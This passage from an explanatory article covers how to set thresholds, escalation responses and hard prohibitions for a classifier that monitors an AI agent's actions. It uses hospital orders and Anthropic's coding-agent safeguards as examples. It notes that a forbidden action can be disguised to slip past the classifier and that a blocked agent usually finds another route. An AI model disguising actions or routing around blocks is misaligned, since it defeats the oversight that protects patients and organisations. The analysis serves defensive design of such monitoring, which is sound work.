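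A later response can prevent more of the harm when the action is reversible. Suppose the agent may have cancelled an appointment by mistake, and a same-day review would undo 90% of the harm. Blocking would prevent only another 5%, so with the other numbers unchanged, blocking would make sense only at a probability above about 43%. If an order goes straight to the pharmacy, a same-day review may prevent nothing, and the hospital has to choose between confirming and blocking.

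Anthropic's scale for grading harm by its coding agent combines severity and reversibility. A score of 0 means a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 means harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company. Anthropic used the scale to grade past sessions, but a hospital could use a similar one to decide in advance how to respond to each type of action.

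How much disruption a response causes also depends on who has to deal with it. Anthropic's coding agent gets the reason for each block and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. That makes blocking less disruptive than asking a person. In a hospital, if the blocked order was the right treatment, another attempt may not help, and the patient has to wait. Anthropic also uses a milder response in some places. When its agent delegates part of a task to a second agent and the classifier finds something suspicious in the finished work, the system passes on the results with a warning.

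### When a fixed prohibition is better

The hospital may not need to score some actions. A fixed prohibition is better when even the most innocent-looking case would score above the threshold. This happens when the possible harm is severe and the agent rarely has a good reason for the action, or when staff have another way to do it. For example, the hospital could forbid its agent to send patient records to any address outside an approved list, and leave unusual requests to the records office. If 20 legitimate requests a month each took an extra 15 minutes, the rule would add five hours a month.

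The hospital can measure how much a prohibition disrupts legitimate work by counting how often that work runs into the rule, without having to find any unsafe actions. A prohibition also removes the need to judge whether the user gave permission, which Anthropic's classifier often gets wrong. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but that the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

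Anthropic has since added "hard denies" to its coding agent. The classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks. Users who want to do this have to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.

A classifier can enforce a prohibition only if it recognises that an action is forbidden, and someone may disguise the action. A stronger prohibition removes the agent's technical ability to act. For example, the e-mail system can reject any address that is not on an approved list, though this would not stop misuse through approved addresses.

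Banning an action works badly when the action is often legitimate. A ban on methotrexate doses above 100 mg would prevent some fatal errors in arthritis patients, but it would also block the much larger infusions that some cancer patients need. The hospital instead needs a rule that takes the diagnosis into account, or a score that flags suspicious orders for a pharmacist to review.

### Can catastrophic harm have a price?

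The expected-cost rule requires a number for m, and many people would object to expressing a patient's death as a number of false alarms. The objection is partly moral, because reviewers' time and a life don't seem to belong on the same scale. The rule is also hard to apply to a very rare catastrophe, because both the probability and the harm are guesses, and a large enough guess for m would justify flagging everything.

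A hospital that uses the strict threshold accepts three more misses a month to avoid 950 false alarms, even if nobody is willing to say how many false alarms a miss is worth. Calculating that ratio at least lets clinicians see what they are accepting and object to it.

The hospital also doesn't need to know exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The loose threshold is better than the strict one for any number between 1,000 and 100,000, provided that reviewers keep up with the alerts, so people whose estimates differ within that range can still agree on the threshold.

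When the best option changes within the range, an evaluator can average over it. The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. It is also equal to the average cost of decisions over every possible threshold probability from 0 to 1. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* criticises it for this reason, since no clinician would consider many of those thresholds. Flores and colleagues therefore limit the average to a plausible range from a to b:

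Average cost = [mean of (y − clipped score)² − mean of (y − clipped y)²] / (b − a)

Here y is 1 for an unsafe case and 0 for a harmless one. Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearer endpoint. Flores and colleagues prefer this to averaging net benefit, which keeps the value of a true positive fixed even though patients disagree about the side effects of treatment.

The paper's example is a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, for which experts have proposed thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. Of four risk models, the one tuned to a threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Over the proposed range of thresholds, it had the best score, with an average loss about 18% lower. A model that performs poorly overall can therefore be the right choice for a particular hospital.

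If the range is very wide, the choice of threshold can depend on how the average is weighted. Suppose a miss is worth between 100 and 10,000 false alarms, so the threshold probability is between about 1% and 0.01%. Weighting each probability equally gives an average of about 0.5%, at which a miss is worth about 200 false alarms, and this favors the strict threshold. Weighting each doubling of the ratio equally gives an average of about 0.21%, or about 470 false alarms, which favors the loose threshold. Flores and colleagues provide a formula for both kinds of average. For a choice between two thresholds, the break-even ratio of 317 is easier to discuss than either average.

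Another approach is to set a hard limit on misses and accept however many false alarms result. The hospital might insist on catching at least 95% of life-threatening actions. This avoids deciding how many false alarms one miss is worth, and it resembles how people think about safety in other fields. But to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of these actions, the hospital would need 59 test cases of them without a single miss. For 99%, it would need 299.

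A stricter limit can also increase false alarms very steeply. With the same bell curves as in the budget example, 95% recall would produce about 2,700 false alarms a month, and 99% about 10,700. The higher recall would catch one more unsafe action every two or three months, with about 20,000 more false alarms for each one caught. Reviewing the alerts at 99% recall would take nearly 1,800 hours a month, and reviewers would probably miss some of the true alerts among so many false ones.

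If a detector can't meet the limit with a tolerable number of false alarms, the hospital should restrict what the agent can do. It could let the agent draft potassium orders but not send them, or require a pharmacist to check every order above a certain dose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although testers in its own study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A pharmacist who checks three orders a day may well be more careful than a tester reviewing dozens of prompts, but the hospital should also test whether that is true.
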